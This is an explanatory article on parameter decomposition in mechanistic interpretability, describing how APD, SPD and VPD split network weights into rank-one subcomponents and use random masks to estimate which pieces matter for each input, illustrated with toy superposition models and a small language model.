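# Estimating which parts of a neural network matter for a given input by random masking

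## What is the network divided into, and what does it mean for a piece to matter?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms trained neural networks have learned. These methods split a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into many simple pieces, then try to identify which pieces the network needs to produce its output for each input. Overlapping teams of researchers, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, have published three versions: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) in June 2025 and adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) in April 2026. The versions differ mainly in how they determine whether a piece matters. SPD scales pieces down by random amounts and checks that the output stays about the same.

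### Weights, activations and superposition

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and transforms it layer by layer. The numbers at any one stage are called activations, and we can write them as a vector $a$. A layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, $W$, and applies a nonlinear function to the result $Wa$. A simple and common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Parameter decomposition studies a network that has finished training, called the target model, and keeps its weights fixed.

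The obvious way to divide a network is into the parts of its architecture, such as neurons or layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the paper that introduced APD, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) say that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations.

Part of the reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. The term comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some of the feature directions have to overlap, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

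Their toy model shows how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It computes $\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where $W$ compresses the input features into a few numbers and $W^\top$ expands them again. When a model with five features and two hidden dimensions is trained on inputs where features are rarely on, the five columns of $W$ tend to settle into a regular pentagon. Neighbouring columns have a cosine of about 0.31 and the others about −0.81, so when only the first feature is on, the other four outputs also receive a signal. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats these off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ as the drawback of the extra capacity. The ReLU removes the negative signals, and a negative bias $b$ can cancel the small positive ones, though it also shrinks the true value somewhat. This works only while few features are on at once.

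The number of features in a real layer is harder to determine. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model, describes a middle regime in which directions already overlap but the network still drops some features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results would generalise to real networks.

### Rank-one pieces, and why there can be more of them than the rank

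SPD and VPD divide the network into rank-one matrices, each the outer product $UV^\top$ of two vectors. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call these matrices subcomponents in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Multiplying one by an activation vector $a$ gives $U(V^\top a)$. The scalar $V^\top a$ measures how much of the read vector $V$'s direction is present in $a$, and it scales the write vector $U$, so the output always lies along $U$.

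Here is a small case:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The three read vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with write vectors $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$. The matrix on the left has rank two, so two pieces would have been enough. One could split it by columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

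or along its diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

All three splits are exact, as are infinitely many others, so arithmetic alone doesn't determine which to use. We can choose by how many pieces each split needs for the inputs the layer receives. If the layer only receives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the column split needs one piece for each input, while the diagonal split needs both. For inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the diagonal split needs one piece for each input and the column split needs both.

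The third piece has no benefit in this tiny example, but extra pieces help under superposition. The squeezing matrix of the pentagon model has two rows and five columns, so its rank is two. Singular value decomposition, the standard way of factoring a matrix into rank-one parts, therefore gives only two pieces. A feature can use just one of them only if its column points along that piece's write vector. No two columns of a pentagon are parallel, so each write vector can match at most one column, and at least three of the five features need both pieces. If the matrix is instead split into its five columns, each feature needs only one piece. Braun and colleagues treat these five single-column matrices as the model's true mechanisms, and note that a method that can't produce more pieces than the rank could not find them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues,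 2026), the VPD paper, describes parameter decomposition as resembling singular value decomposition, except that it allows more pieces than the rank and looks for pieces with similar effects downstream.

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix, but a mechanism can span several weight matrices. Subcomponents that act together, possibly across matrices, form a component. APD learned whole components directly, whereas SPD and VPD learn subcomponents, which are then grouped separately.

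### Three aims, and the leftovers

Braun and colleagues derive three aims for a decomposition from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of the data is the shortest. The pieces should sum to the original weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be necessary on any given input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity). Without the simplicity aim, the entire network could count as a single piece. The VPD paper adds a fourth aim, mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that every set of pieces containing the important ones reproduce the output.

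The rank-one form provides much of the simplicity, but not all of it. In some VPD runs, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that subcomponents were doing two unrelated jobs, one when the activations pointed along the read vector and another when they pointed against it.

For the first aim SPD uses the faithfulness loss, the mean squared gap between the weights and the sum of the pieces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{i,j}-\sum_{c}U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2$$

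Here $l$ runs over the weight matrices, $c$ over the subcomponents of each, and $N$ is the number of parameters in the target model. If the example above had only its first two pieces, all four entries would be off by 1 and the loss would be 1. (APD and SPD don't split the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying. They treat them as one piece that is always on.)

Training drives this loss down without quite reaching zero. VPD therefore gives the remainder a place of its own, a delta-component for each matrix:

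$$\Delta^l = W^l-\sum_c \vec U^l_c(\vec V^l_c)^\top$$

In the two-piece example, $\Delta$ would be the matrix of ones. Including the delta-components makes the sum exact by construction. A separate penalty keeps them small, and VPD fixes their importance at zero on every input, so the network has to work without them.

The last rule, that unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination and by any amount, excludes decompositions that sum to the target model's weights but don't describe how the model works. Braun and colleagues give an example built from expert networks, each good at one of the target model's tasks but unrelated to its inner workings. The final piece is the target's weights minus all the experts. The pieces then sum exactly to the target's weights, and on any input a single expert reproduces the output. But if you keep the right expert and add back half of the final piece,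 the output is no longer correct.

Something like this can happen by accident. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which includes a decomposition of the language model GPT-2 small on just two sentences, warns that when a decomposition covers little of the original model, training can write new computation into the unused components. The result may be compact but no longer explains the original model.

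The leftover delta-components look small in VPD's own language model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters. With them removed and every subcomponent at full strength, the model had a validation loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the target model. This gap is more substantial in terms of training, since the target model had already reached a loss of 2.72 after about 82% of its pretraining compute.

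### Ablation, and APD's way of guessing its result

Ablating a piece means scaling it down, partly or to zero, during a forward pass. A piece matters on an input to the extent that ablating it changes the network's output. In the three-piece split, the third piece reads $1-1=0$ on the input $(1,-1)$ and contributes nothing, so ablating it doesn't change the output. On the input $(1,0)$, the full matrix returns $(3,1)$, but without the third piece it returns $(2,0)$. The piece therefore matters on this input, unless something later in the network removes the difference, such as a ReLU that stays at zero either way. SPD expresses how much a piece matters as a number between 0 and 1 for each piece and input.

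Measuring it directly is hopeless. A hundred pieces allow $2^{100}$ combinations of full removals, each costing a forward pass, before one even considers partial ones. APD therefore estimated the effect of removal from gradients. For component $P_c$ and input $x$ it computed an attribution:

$$A_c(x)=\Big[\frac{1}{d_L}\sum_{o}\big(P_c\cdot\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

Here $f_o(x)$ is output $o$ of the target model, and $\nabla_\theta f_o(x)$ is its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. The dot product multiplies each weight in the component by the matching slope and adds up the results. This gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the component were removed. The formula then takes the root mean square of these estimates over the $d_L$ outputs.

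APD then summed the $k$ components with the largest attributions and ran a second forward pass with only that sum. The training loss penalized differences between this pass's output and the target model's output. It also included the faithfulness loss and a penalty on the singular values of the active components, which pushed them towards low rank. In practice $k$ was an average over a batch of inputs, so one input could use more components than another.

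The scheme worked on toy networks, with a lot of tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced it in the SPD paper for several reasons, most of which the APD paper had already partly acknowledged.

First-order estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, compares two options with scores 10 and 0, and a single component supplies the entire 10. The first option gets a probability of about 0.99995. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient estimate of the drop in probability from removing the component is only about 0.0005. Actually removing it makes the scores equal and lowers the probability by about 0.5, roughly a thousand times as much. Braun and colleagues name this case, the saturated softmax, as one where their attributions would fail, and attention layers in language models contain many softmaxes.

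Someone also has to choose $k$, and even in a toy network with a known answer, no choice worked well. One of APD's test networks had 100 input features, each active with probability 0.01. Setting $k=1$ matches the average of one active feature per input, but features arrive at random, so some batches contain more active features than there are slots for active components. With $k=1$, more of the components learned to handle two features at once. Braun and colleagues settled on $k=1.28$, which gives about 328 slots for a batch of 256 inputs. Most batches then had spare slots, which APD filled by spreading the computation for some features over several components. For a language model, nobody knows the right $k$ in advance, and there is no reason to think one value suits all inputs.

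The selection step makes both problems worse. Gradients from the sparse pass reach only the selected components. If a poor attribution leaves out a component that should be included, the reconstruction error can't correct the omission on that input, and training teaches the wrong components to perform its function. A hard cut-off also makes the loss jump whenever two components swap places in the ranking, which tends to destabilise training.

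APD components also take a lot of memory. Each is a full vector in parameter space, with an entry for every weight it might affect. The matrices that VPD decomposes in its 67-million-parameter model hold about 28 million weights, so a thousand full-rank components would take 28 billion numbers. A rank-one subcomponent of one of that model's 768-by-3,072 matrices takes 3,840 numbers. Memory use was probably the deciding objection to APD's components, since better attributions would not have reduced it.

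Braun and colleagues listed several possible fixes for their attributions, including learning a separate mask (a multiplier that scales a component down) for each component on each input. SPD uses a variant of this. It learns how far each component can be scaled down on a given input, draws masks at random within that range, and runs the network with them to see what happens.

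## Why is importance worked out separately for each input?

A network doesn't use all of its weights on every input, so SPD sets the range for each piece's random mask separately for each input. A piece goes unused when its read vector is perpendicular to the current activations, or when a later ReLU outputs zero with or without it.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use every mechanism equally on every input. If it did, there would be no separable parts to find.

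### The pentagon, one input at a time

The pentagon model, which compresses five features with $W$ and expands them again with $W^\top$, shows both cases. We assume that the columns of $W$, written $w_1$ to $w_5$, each have length 1 and that every output has a bias of −0.31.

If we split $W$ into its five columns, piece $c$ receives only the strength of feature $c$. When only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, pieces 2 to 5 receive zero, so the hidden vector is $w_1$ whether we halve them, remove them or leave them alone. If we remove piece 1, the hidden vector becomes zero, and so does the first output, which is 0.69 in the target model. The importances of the five pieces on this input are therefore 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. When only feature 2 is on, they are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

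The second matrix, $W^\top$, also splits into five pieces, whose read vectors are the corners of the pentagon. When only feature 1 is on, their readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and the bias and the ReLU bring the last four outputs to zero. Those outputs stay at zero if we multiply any of the last four readings by any number between 0 and 1 before adding the bias, so pieces 2 to 5 of the second matrix are also unimportant for this input.

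The ReLU doesn't help when the wrong features are active together. When features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, the reading for piece 2 of the second matrix is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the second output is 0.31 even though feature 2 is absent. Outputs 1 and 3 are both zero, because their readings of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 are too small to overcome the bias. The toy model gets this input completely wrong. Importance is still well defined, because it concerns what the target model needs to produce its own output, even when that output is wrong. In the second matrix, piece 2 is the only important piece on this input, although its feature is absent.

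Calculating importance separately for each input doesn't force the answer to be sparse, because some matrices need all their parts for almost every input. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues built an example by inserting a two-by-two identity matrix between the two steps of the toy model. Every feature has to pass through this matrix, so almost every input should need both of its rank-one pieces. Using more pieces doesn't help. The identity matrix also equals the sum of the five matrices $\tfrac{2}{5}w_c w_c^\top$, one for each corner of the pentagon, but when feature 1 is on, the matching piece supplies only 40% of the hidden vector. Dropping the other four would remove the remaining 60% and ruin the output.

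### What an average over the dataset hides

Suppose each of the five features is on in 5% of inputs. The importance of each column of $W$, averaged over the dataset, is then about 0.05. A piece that we could scale down to 5% of its strength on every input would have the same average. Removing that piece would do at most a little damage on each input, while removing a column of $W$ would destroy the output on 5% of inputs. A rule that deleted every piece with an average below 0.1 would delete all of $W$.

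We also can't use averages to work out which pieces belong together. Two pieces with averages of 0.05 might be necessary on the same 5% of inputs, in which case they are probably parts of one mechanism, or they might never be necessary on the same input.

Something like this happened in VPD's language model. Attention layers move information between tokens, the words and word fragments that the model takes as input. Each token produces a query, the layer compares it with keys from earlier tokens, and the tokens whose keys match best contribute most. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated pieces of one layer's query matrix and measured the average attention to tokens at each distance back. Ablating one piece, which was important on 96.7% of tokens, sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly. Ablating the other query pieces had no distinguishable effect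 on the average, but at least one of them has a clear role in phrases like "there is", as discussed below.

The same layer has a key piece that is important on 16% of tokens. The list of those tokens is much more informative than the percentage, which by itself suggests a piece of middling value. The tokens are mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines, with some common words such as "the" and "and". Based on this and the attention patterns, Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the piece helps the model keep track of the last syntactic boundary.

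Importance averaged over inputs is used only to count the pieces that a decomposition uses at all. A piece counts if its mean importance is above one in a million. The threshold has to be very low because a piece that is indispensable on two tokens in every million would still be a real part of the model.

### Masks learned once for a whole task

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues cite Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber's *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021) and Cao, Sanh and Rush's *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) as earlier examples of learning fixed masks for parts of a network. The VPD paper describes such methods as learning one mask for a set of inputs, usually over individual weights. The SPD paper adds that later circuit-finding work adapted one of these procedures to find the nodes that matter for a task. That work tested the nodes by activation patching,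 which replaces a node's activation with a baseline such as zero or the mean.

A fixed mask has to keep everything that any input in the set needs. For the pentagon that means all five columns, so the mask doesn't show which columns matter for a given input, although a typical input needs one or none. If training tolerates some error, the mask can drop rarely used pieces, but it then fails on the inputs that need them. Narrowing the set of inputs helps, but someone has to decide in advance what the tasks are, and nobody has a complete list for a language model.

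A fixed mask is better for some purposes. Permanently deleting weights while preserving one skill, for example, requires a single choice of weights for all inputs. Parameter decomposition is instead used to list the model's mechanisms and identify the inputs on which each one operates.

Working out importance separately for each input requires many values. VPD split its language model into 38,912 subcomponents, so a text of the maximum length, 512 tokens, has nearly 20 million importance values. Fitting a separate mask to every text would be very slow and would give no values for new texts. SPD and VPD instead train a function that predicts the importances from the target model's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no earlier method that learned to predict how far each part of a model can be ablated on a given input.

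In a language model, "per input" means per token position. The target model applies the same weight matrix at every position, but the masked model applies a different version at each one, because each position has its own importances and therefore its own masks. Attention carries information forward, so a piece can be important at one position because it affects the output at a later one.

The same word can need different subcomponents at different places in a sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a subcomponent in the third of their model's four layers that is important primarily on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its importance is 1.0 on "do" and the first "like", where it responds strongly to the activations (12.7 and 19.1). On the second "like", which is not a verb, its importance is 0 and its response is only 2.9. A table with one importance value per word would be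 wrong for at least one "like". By the third layer, the activations at each "like" also carry information about the words before it, so the subcomponent's read vector can distinguish the two.

### Importance and activation

In the "like" example, importance and the strength of the response rise and fall together. That might suggest skipping the importance calculation and simply checking how strongly each piece responds. The VPD paper defines this response, the subcomponent activation, as

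$$s_c=\lVert U_c\rVert\,(V_c^\top a)$$

where $a$ is the activation vector that the matrix receives. The length of $U_c$ has to be there because doubling $V_c$ and halving $U_c$ leaves the piece unchanged, so $V_c^\top a$ alone has no fixed scale.

Subcomponent activation is easy to compute and needs no trained predictor. But it is a local measure, and later parts of the network may suppress the effect of a strong response. In the pentagon with only feature 1 on, for example, pieces 3 and 4 of the second matrix have activations of −0.81 but importances of 0, because the ReLU discards their output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that under superposition in general, more pieces will respond to an activation vector than matter for the output.

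Bushnaq and colleagues' clearest example from the language model is a query piece in the second layer. It responds strongly to copula verbs, which link a subject to a description ("is", "are", "seems", "remains"), but it is unimportant on many of them. For example, it has a high activation but no importance on some copula tokens in texts containing "the challenge is enormous" and "postcritically finite systems are dense". It is important on verbs in phrases such as "it's hard to move on" and "There are simply different drinks". They noticed that the piece is typically important when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and usually unimportant when the subject is "she", "he" or "they", though there are exceptions to both patterns.

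The reason lies in how attention works. The score between a position $t$ and an earlier position $t'$ is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces. Leaving out a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, each pair contributes

$$(V_Q^\top a_t)\,(U_Q^\top U_K)\,(V_K^\top a_{t'})$$

The first factor is how strongly the query piece responds to the verb, the second is how well the two pieces match, and the third is how strongly the key piece responds to the earlier word. If no earlier word activates a matching key piece, the third factor is close to zero, so a large first factor makes no difference. Two key pieces match this query piece well. One responds to "it", and the other responds mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

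The match doesn't depend much on grammar. Bushnaq and colleagues call the combination with the "it" piece overzealous, since a verb late in a text often attends back to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. So whether the query piece matters on a given "is" can depend on a word many tokens earlier, and its activation on "is" isn't enough to determine this. Importance does take the earlier word into account, but its values come from a trained function, which can be wrong.

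### Important relative to what?

An importance value depends on which changes to the output count, and SPD and VPD count all of them. The language model gives a probability to each of 50,277 possible next tokens at every position, and a piece is important if ablating it changes any of these probabilities anywhere in the text. Many of the pieces that are important on a sentence therefore have nothing to do with a particular prediction, so finding the pieces behind that prediction requires a new set of importances.

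Importance also depends on how one measures the change. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the measure open in their definition, but suggest mean squared error or, for language models, the KL-divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. These can disagree. In the earlier softmax with scores of 10 and 0, suppose removing a piece lowers the 10 to 8. The squared error on that score is 4, which is large, but the first option's probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.9997, and the KL-divergence is about 0.0002. The piece would therefore be important under a loss on the scores, but probably not under a loss on the probabilities.

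Importance also depends on what else might be missing. Suppose two pieces each add 1 to the same place and a later step caps the total at 1. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. To keep the output intact for every permitted pair of masks, the two pieces' importances must add up to at least 1. One solution gives the first piece an importance of 1 and the second 0, although removing the first piece alone doesn't change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that importance and causal dependence can differ in this way, and they mention self-repair, in which a network still produces the right output after losing a part that it normally uses.

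Finally, the importance values are relative to the training data. VPD decomposed its model on a broad collection of text, and both the pieces and the function that predicts their importance fit that collection. The function has to extrapolate on kinds of text that the collection doesn't contain. Decomposing the model on other data would also give different pieces. If features 1 and 2 of the pentagon always came on together at equal strength, one rank-one piece that reads their average and writes $w_1 + w_2$ could replace both columns. Bushnaq and colleagues propose using this dependence by decomposing a model on a narrow subset of its data, which might take much less compute and would recover only the pieces relevant to that subset.

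## How do random masks test whether a subcomponent is needed?

A subcomponent's importance limits how far SPD can randomly scale it down. If the output then differs a lot from the target model's, some importances are too low for this input, or the subcomponents are wrong.

### From importance to mask

Suppose subcomponent $c$ has importance $g_c(x)$ on input $x$. Its mask, the number that multiplies it during one forward pass, is

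$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\in[0,1]$$

The number $r_c$, called the source, sets where the mask falls in its range. At $r_c=0$ the mask is $g_c$, the lowest permitted value, and at $r_c=1$ the subcomponent has its full strength. For example, a subcomponent with importance 0.6 and source 0.5 gets a mask of 0.8. The mask is always 1 if the importance is 1, but if the importance is 0, the mask equals the source and can take any value from 0 to 1.

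The masked subcomponents of each matrix add up to a new matrix, $W'(x,r)=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top$. Bushnaq and colleagues require the network to give nearly the same output with these matrices as with the original ones, whatever the sources are:

$$f\big(x\mid W'(x,r)\big)\approx f(x\mid W)\quad\text{for every } r$$

Every subcomponent of every matrix has its own source, and in a language model it has a separate source at each token position. VPD also adds a source for each delta-component. The importance of a delta-component is always zero, so its mask equals its source.

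The three-piece split from earlier makes a convenient test case. With the first two pieces at full strength and a mask of $m$ on the third, the matrix becomes

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}2+m&m\\m&2+m\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input $(1,-1)$ this returns $(2,-2)$ for any $m$, so the third piece can have an importance of 0. On $(1,0)$ it returns $(2+m,m)$, while the target returns $(3,1)$. With an importance of 0, the output could be $(2,0)$, while an importance of 0.9 keeps both numbers within 0.1 of the target. Whether 0.9 is high enough depends on how much error we accept, because the definition sets no tolerance.

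If the decomposition had only the first two pieces, the delta-component would be the matrix of ones, and its mask would vary between 0 and 1 on every input. The same errors would appear on $(1,0)$, but the delta-component has no importance that training could raise, so training could reduce the errors only by changing the subcomponents.

The upper end of the range is always 1 because the target model uses all of its weights at full strength. An importance of 0.95 therefore means we can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent.

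### Sampling the masks

Nobody can check the requirement for every $r$, since there are infinitely many values. SPD instead draws every source uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes each mask uniform between $g_c$ and 1. The stochastic reconstruction loss is the average difference over $S$ such draws:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\Big(f\big(x\mid W'(x,r^{(s)})\big),\,f(x\mid W)\Big)$$

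Here $D$ is the chosen measure of the difference between two outputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step ($S=1$) was enough for SPD, and they report in the VPD paper that more draws gave similar training behaviour. A single draw has the same expected loss as the average of many draws. It is noisier, but training uses fresh masks at every step. For the pentagon model, SPD ran for 40,000 steps with 4,096 inputs per batch and separate masks for each input, or about 164 million draws in total.

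(The team originally used an early version of this loss only to evaluate decompositions. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, suggested training on it.)

Masking every matrix at once makes the training signal noisy, so SPD adds a layerwise loss that masks one matrix at a time. The other matrices stay as they are in the target model, and the loss still compares the final outputs. This takes one forward pass per matrix, and VPD's language model has 24 matrices. VPD instead picks a random number of matrices at each token position and masks only those, so a single forward pass can test anything from one masked matrix to all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD's two losses worked better together than either did alone because they covered more varied ablations.

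A low average loss is weaker than the original requirement. If the average over all sources were exactly zero, the output would have to match for every $r$, assuming the output changes continuously with the masks. Training never quite reaches zero, and a small average can include a few masks with large errors. VPD therefore also trains on masks it has optimised to make the error as large as possible.

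### The expected error when contributions add up

A simplified case shows what the random masks penalise. Suppose the output is one number, the sum of a contribution $z_c$ from each subcomponent, and nothing nonlinear happens afterwards. Masking removes $(1-g_c)(1-r_c)z_c$ from each contribution. Since $1-r_c$ is uniform, with mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $\tfrac1{12}$, and the sources are independent, the expected squared error is

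$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}^2]=\Big(\tfrac12\sum_c(1-g_c)z_c\Big)^2+\tfrac1{12}\sum_c(1-g_c)^2z_c^2$$

The first term is the square of the average error, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. The second term comes from the differences between the masks and is a sum of squares, so its contributions cannot cancel.

Suppose two subcomponents contribute +1 and −1, and both have an importance of 0. The output is 0 whether both are at full strength or both are fully removed, so a test that removes all the unimportant subcomponents together would find no error. Under random masks the first term is zero but the second is $\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac16$, so training can detect the error. The worst permitted mask removes one subcomponent and keeps the other, which gives an error of 1.

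Raising just one of the two importances to 1 increases the expected error from $\tfrac16$ to $\tfrac13$, because one contribution is now fixed while the other still shrinks by half on average. The error falls to zero when both are raised to 1. To keep the error small for every $r$, both importances have to be close to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise count two components as important if they can be removed together but not separately.

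Using random masks instead of testing only joint removal can affect which decomposition training favors. Suppose a layer computes $x_1-x_2$. We could use two pieces, one contributing $x_1$ and the other $-x_2$, or a single rank-one piece that computes the difference. On the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both versions need one piece. On $(1,1)$, the single piece outputs zero and is unimportant. The two separate pieces contribute $+1$ and $-1$, so both are important under random masks. If we tested only removing them together, neither would be important, and there would be no reason to prefer the single piece.

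The requirement can also be stricter than it should be. Suppose the +1 and −1 come from different matrices but belong to a single component, which we would only want to scale as a whole. Scaling both by the same amount leaves the output at 0, but SPD gives them separate sources. The VPD paper acknowledges that, because subcomponents are grouped after training, the masks test combinations that no longer matter after grouping. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

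In a real network, later nonlinearities can suppress or amplify these errors, so the formula is only a rough guide. The cancellation can still occur wherever subcomponents write to the same activations.

### Why not set the mask equal to the importance?

Using $g_c$ itself as the mask would be simpler, but it would test only one setting of the weights for each input, with all the unimportant subcomponents removed together. The VPD paper describes a decomposition that passes this test perfectly even though it explains nothing.

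An extreme version of the earlier example of expert networks has a separate made-up component $\theta_x$ for every input $x$ in the dataset. Each has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. A final component again supplies the difference from the target's weights and has an importance of 0 on every input. The result is a lookup table of the training data, which one could build without looking inside the target model and which would not work on new inputs.

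Random masks expose it, as a small example shows. Suppose the target has a single weight of 2, so its output is $2x$, and the dataset contains two nonzero inputs. Each made-up component is also a weight of 2, and the final component is $2-4=-2$. On the first input, the first component alone gives the right answer. With random masks $r_2$ and $r_3$ on the other two, the weight becomes $2+2r_2-2r_3$, which contains the same cancelling pair as before at twice the size. At $x=1$, the expected squared error is $\tfrac23$.

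The error grows quickly with the size of the table. With 1,000 inputs, there are 999 unneeded weights of 2 and a final component of −1,998. Removing all of them still causes no error because they cancel exactly, but under random masks the expected squared error at $x=1$ is 333,000.

The stricter requirement also lets us combine explanations of different inputs. Suppose the network needs the set $S_1$ on input $x_1$ and the set $S_2$ on input $x_2$, with every importance either 0 or 1. On $x_1$, the members of $S_2$ that are not in $S_1$ are unimportant, so we can set their sources to 1 and all the other sources to 0. This is a permitted mask, and it leaves exactly the union of the two sets:

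$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)$$

The same argument works for $x_2$, so one network containing both sets handles both inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to extend this from single inputs to a narrow behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model. The lookup table fails at the first step because the union of its first two components has a weight of 4, which gives twice the right answer on both inputs.

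Research on circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that produce some behaviour, has run into the same problem. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a test monotonic if adding parts to a passing circuit can never make it fail. They illustrate a non-monotonic test with a toy network that combines its parts by exclusive-or. One part carries the correct answer, while two others carry the same irrelevant input and cancel. The circuit made of all three passes, and removing any single part makes it fail, but removing the cancelling pair leaves a smaller circuit that passes. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, trying to remove each part once always leaves a circuit that contains no smaller passing circuit.

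Testing every subset of full removals would still miss partial removals. Suppose a subcomponent with mask $m$ affects the output through two ReLUs that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(m)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m-\tfrac12)$. The result is 0 at both $m=0$ and $m=1$, but $\tfrac12$ at $m=\tfrac12$. An on-off test would show no effect, even though partially removing the subcomponent changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues reason that if a subcomponent is unused, it shouldn't matter how much we scale it down.

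Drawing masks above $g$ also has practical benefits. If a mask were fixed at 0, the reconstruction loss couldn't correct a subcomponent left out by mistake, which was a problem in APD. With random masks, the loss almost always sends some gradient through every subcomponent, even one whose importance is wrongly 0. Random masks also help keep subcomponents at the right size. If an important subcomponent's mask were fixed at 0.95, it would always run 5% too weak, and training might enlarge its weights to compensate. In SPD, the mask can be as high as 1, so a slightly low importance does much less harm.

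### What replaces the part that is removed?

In most ablation studies, researchers change activations and keep the weights fixed. They have to choose a value to replace each activation they remove, and the results can depend heavily on that choice.

Masking usually replaces a subcomponent's activation with zero, its average over some dataset, or its value on another input drawn at random. Some studies use a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that any replacement can do two kinds of damage. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect one wants to measure, but it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The rest of the network may then respond as if it had received another input, or produce activations that never occurred in training.

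Their optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that makes the average loss as small as possible:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the original model's output, and $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when part $A$ has the value $a$. No input-independent replacement can give a smaller average loss than the constant. The constant also carries no information about the input, so any extra loss from another input-independent replacement must come from spoofing.

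Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component (an attention head or MLP block), the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, and 17.7% of the loss with a value from a random input. So for a typical component of this model, nearly nine-tenths of the effect measured by zero ablation came from putting in a bad value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a consequence, the extracted submodel had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

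Parameter decomposition only partly avoids the choice of a baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it avoids this choice because it ablates weights, but multiplying $UV^\top$ by $m$ has the same effect as multiplying the reading $V^\top a$ by $m$, so fully removing a subcomponent is zero ablation of its reading. Suppose a subcomponent writes the same vector on every input. Mean ablation would leave the output unchanged, so the subcomponent would count as unimportant. Under SPD it would count as important on every input, provided that the network uses the vector. That seems right for a list of the weights that produce the output, but it doesn't tell us whether the subcomponent carries information about the input.

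SPD has an advantage over zero ablation of neurons or attention heads because it learns the directions it ablates. Neurons are fixed by the architecture, and zero may be an unusual activation for them. SPD's training favours directions that let as many subcomponents as possible go to zero without harm. It also requires the right output when subcomponents are partly ablated, not only at a single baseline.

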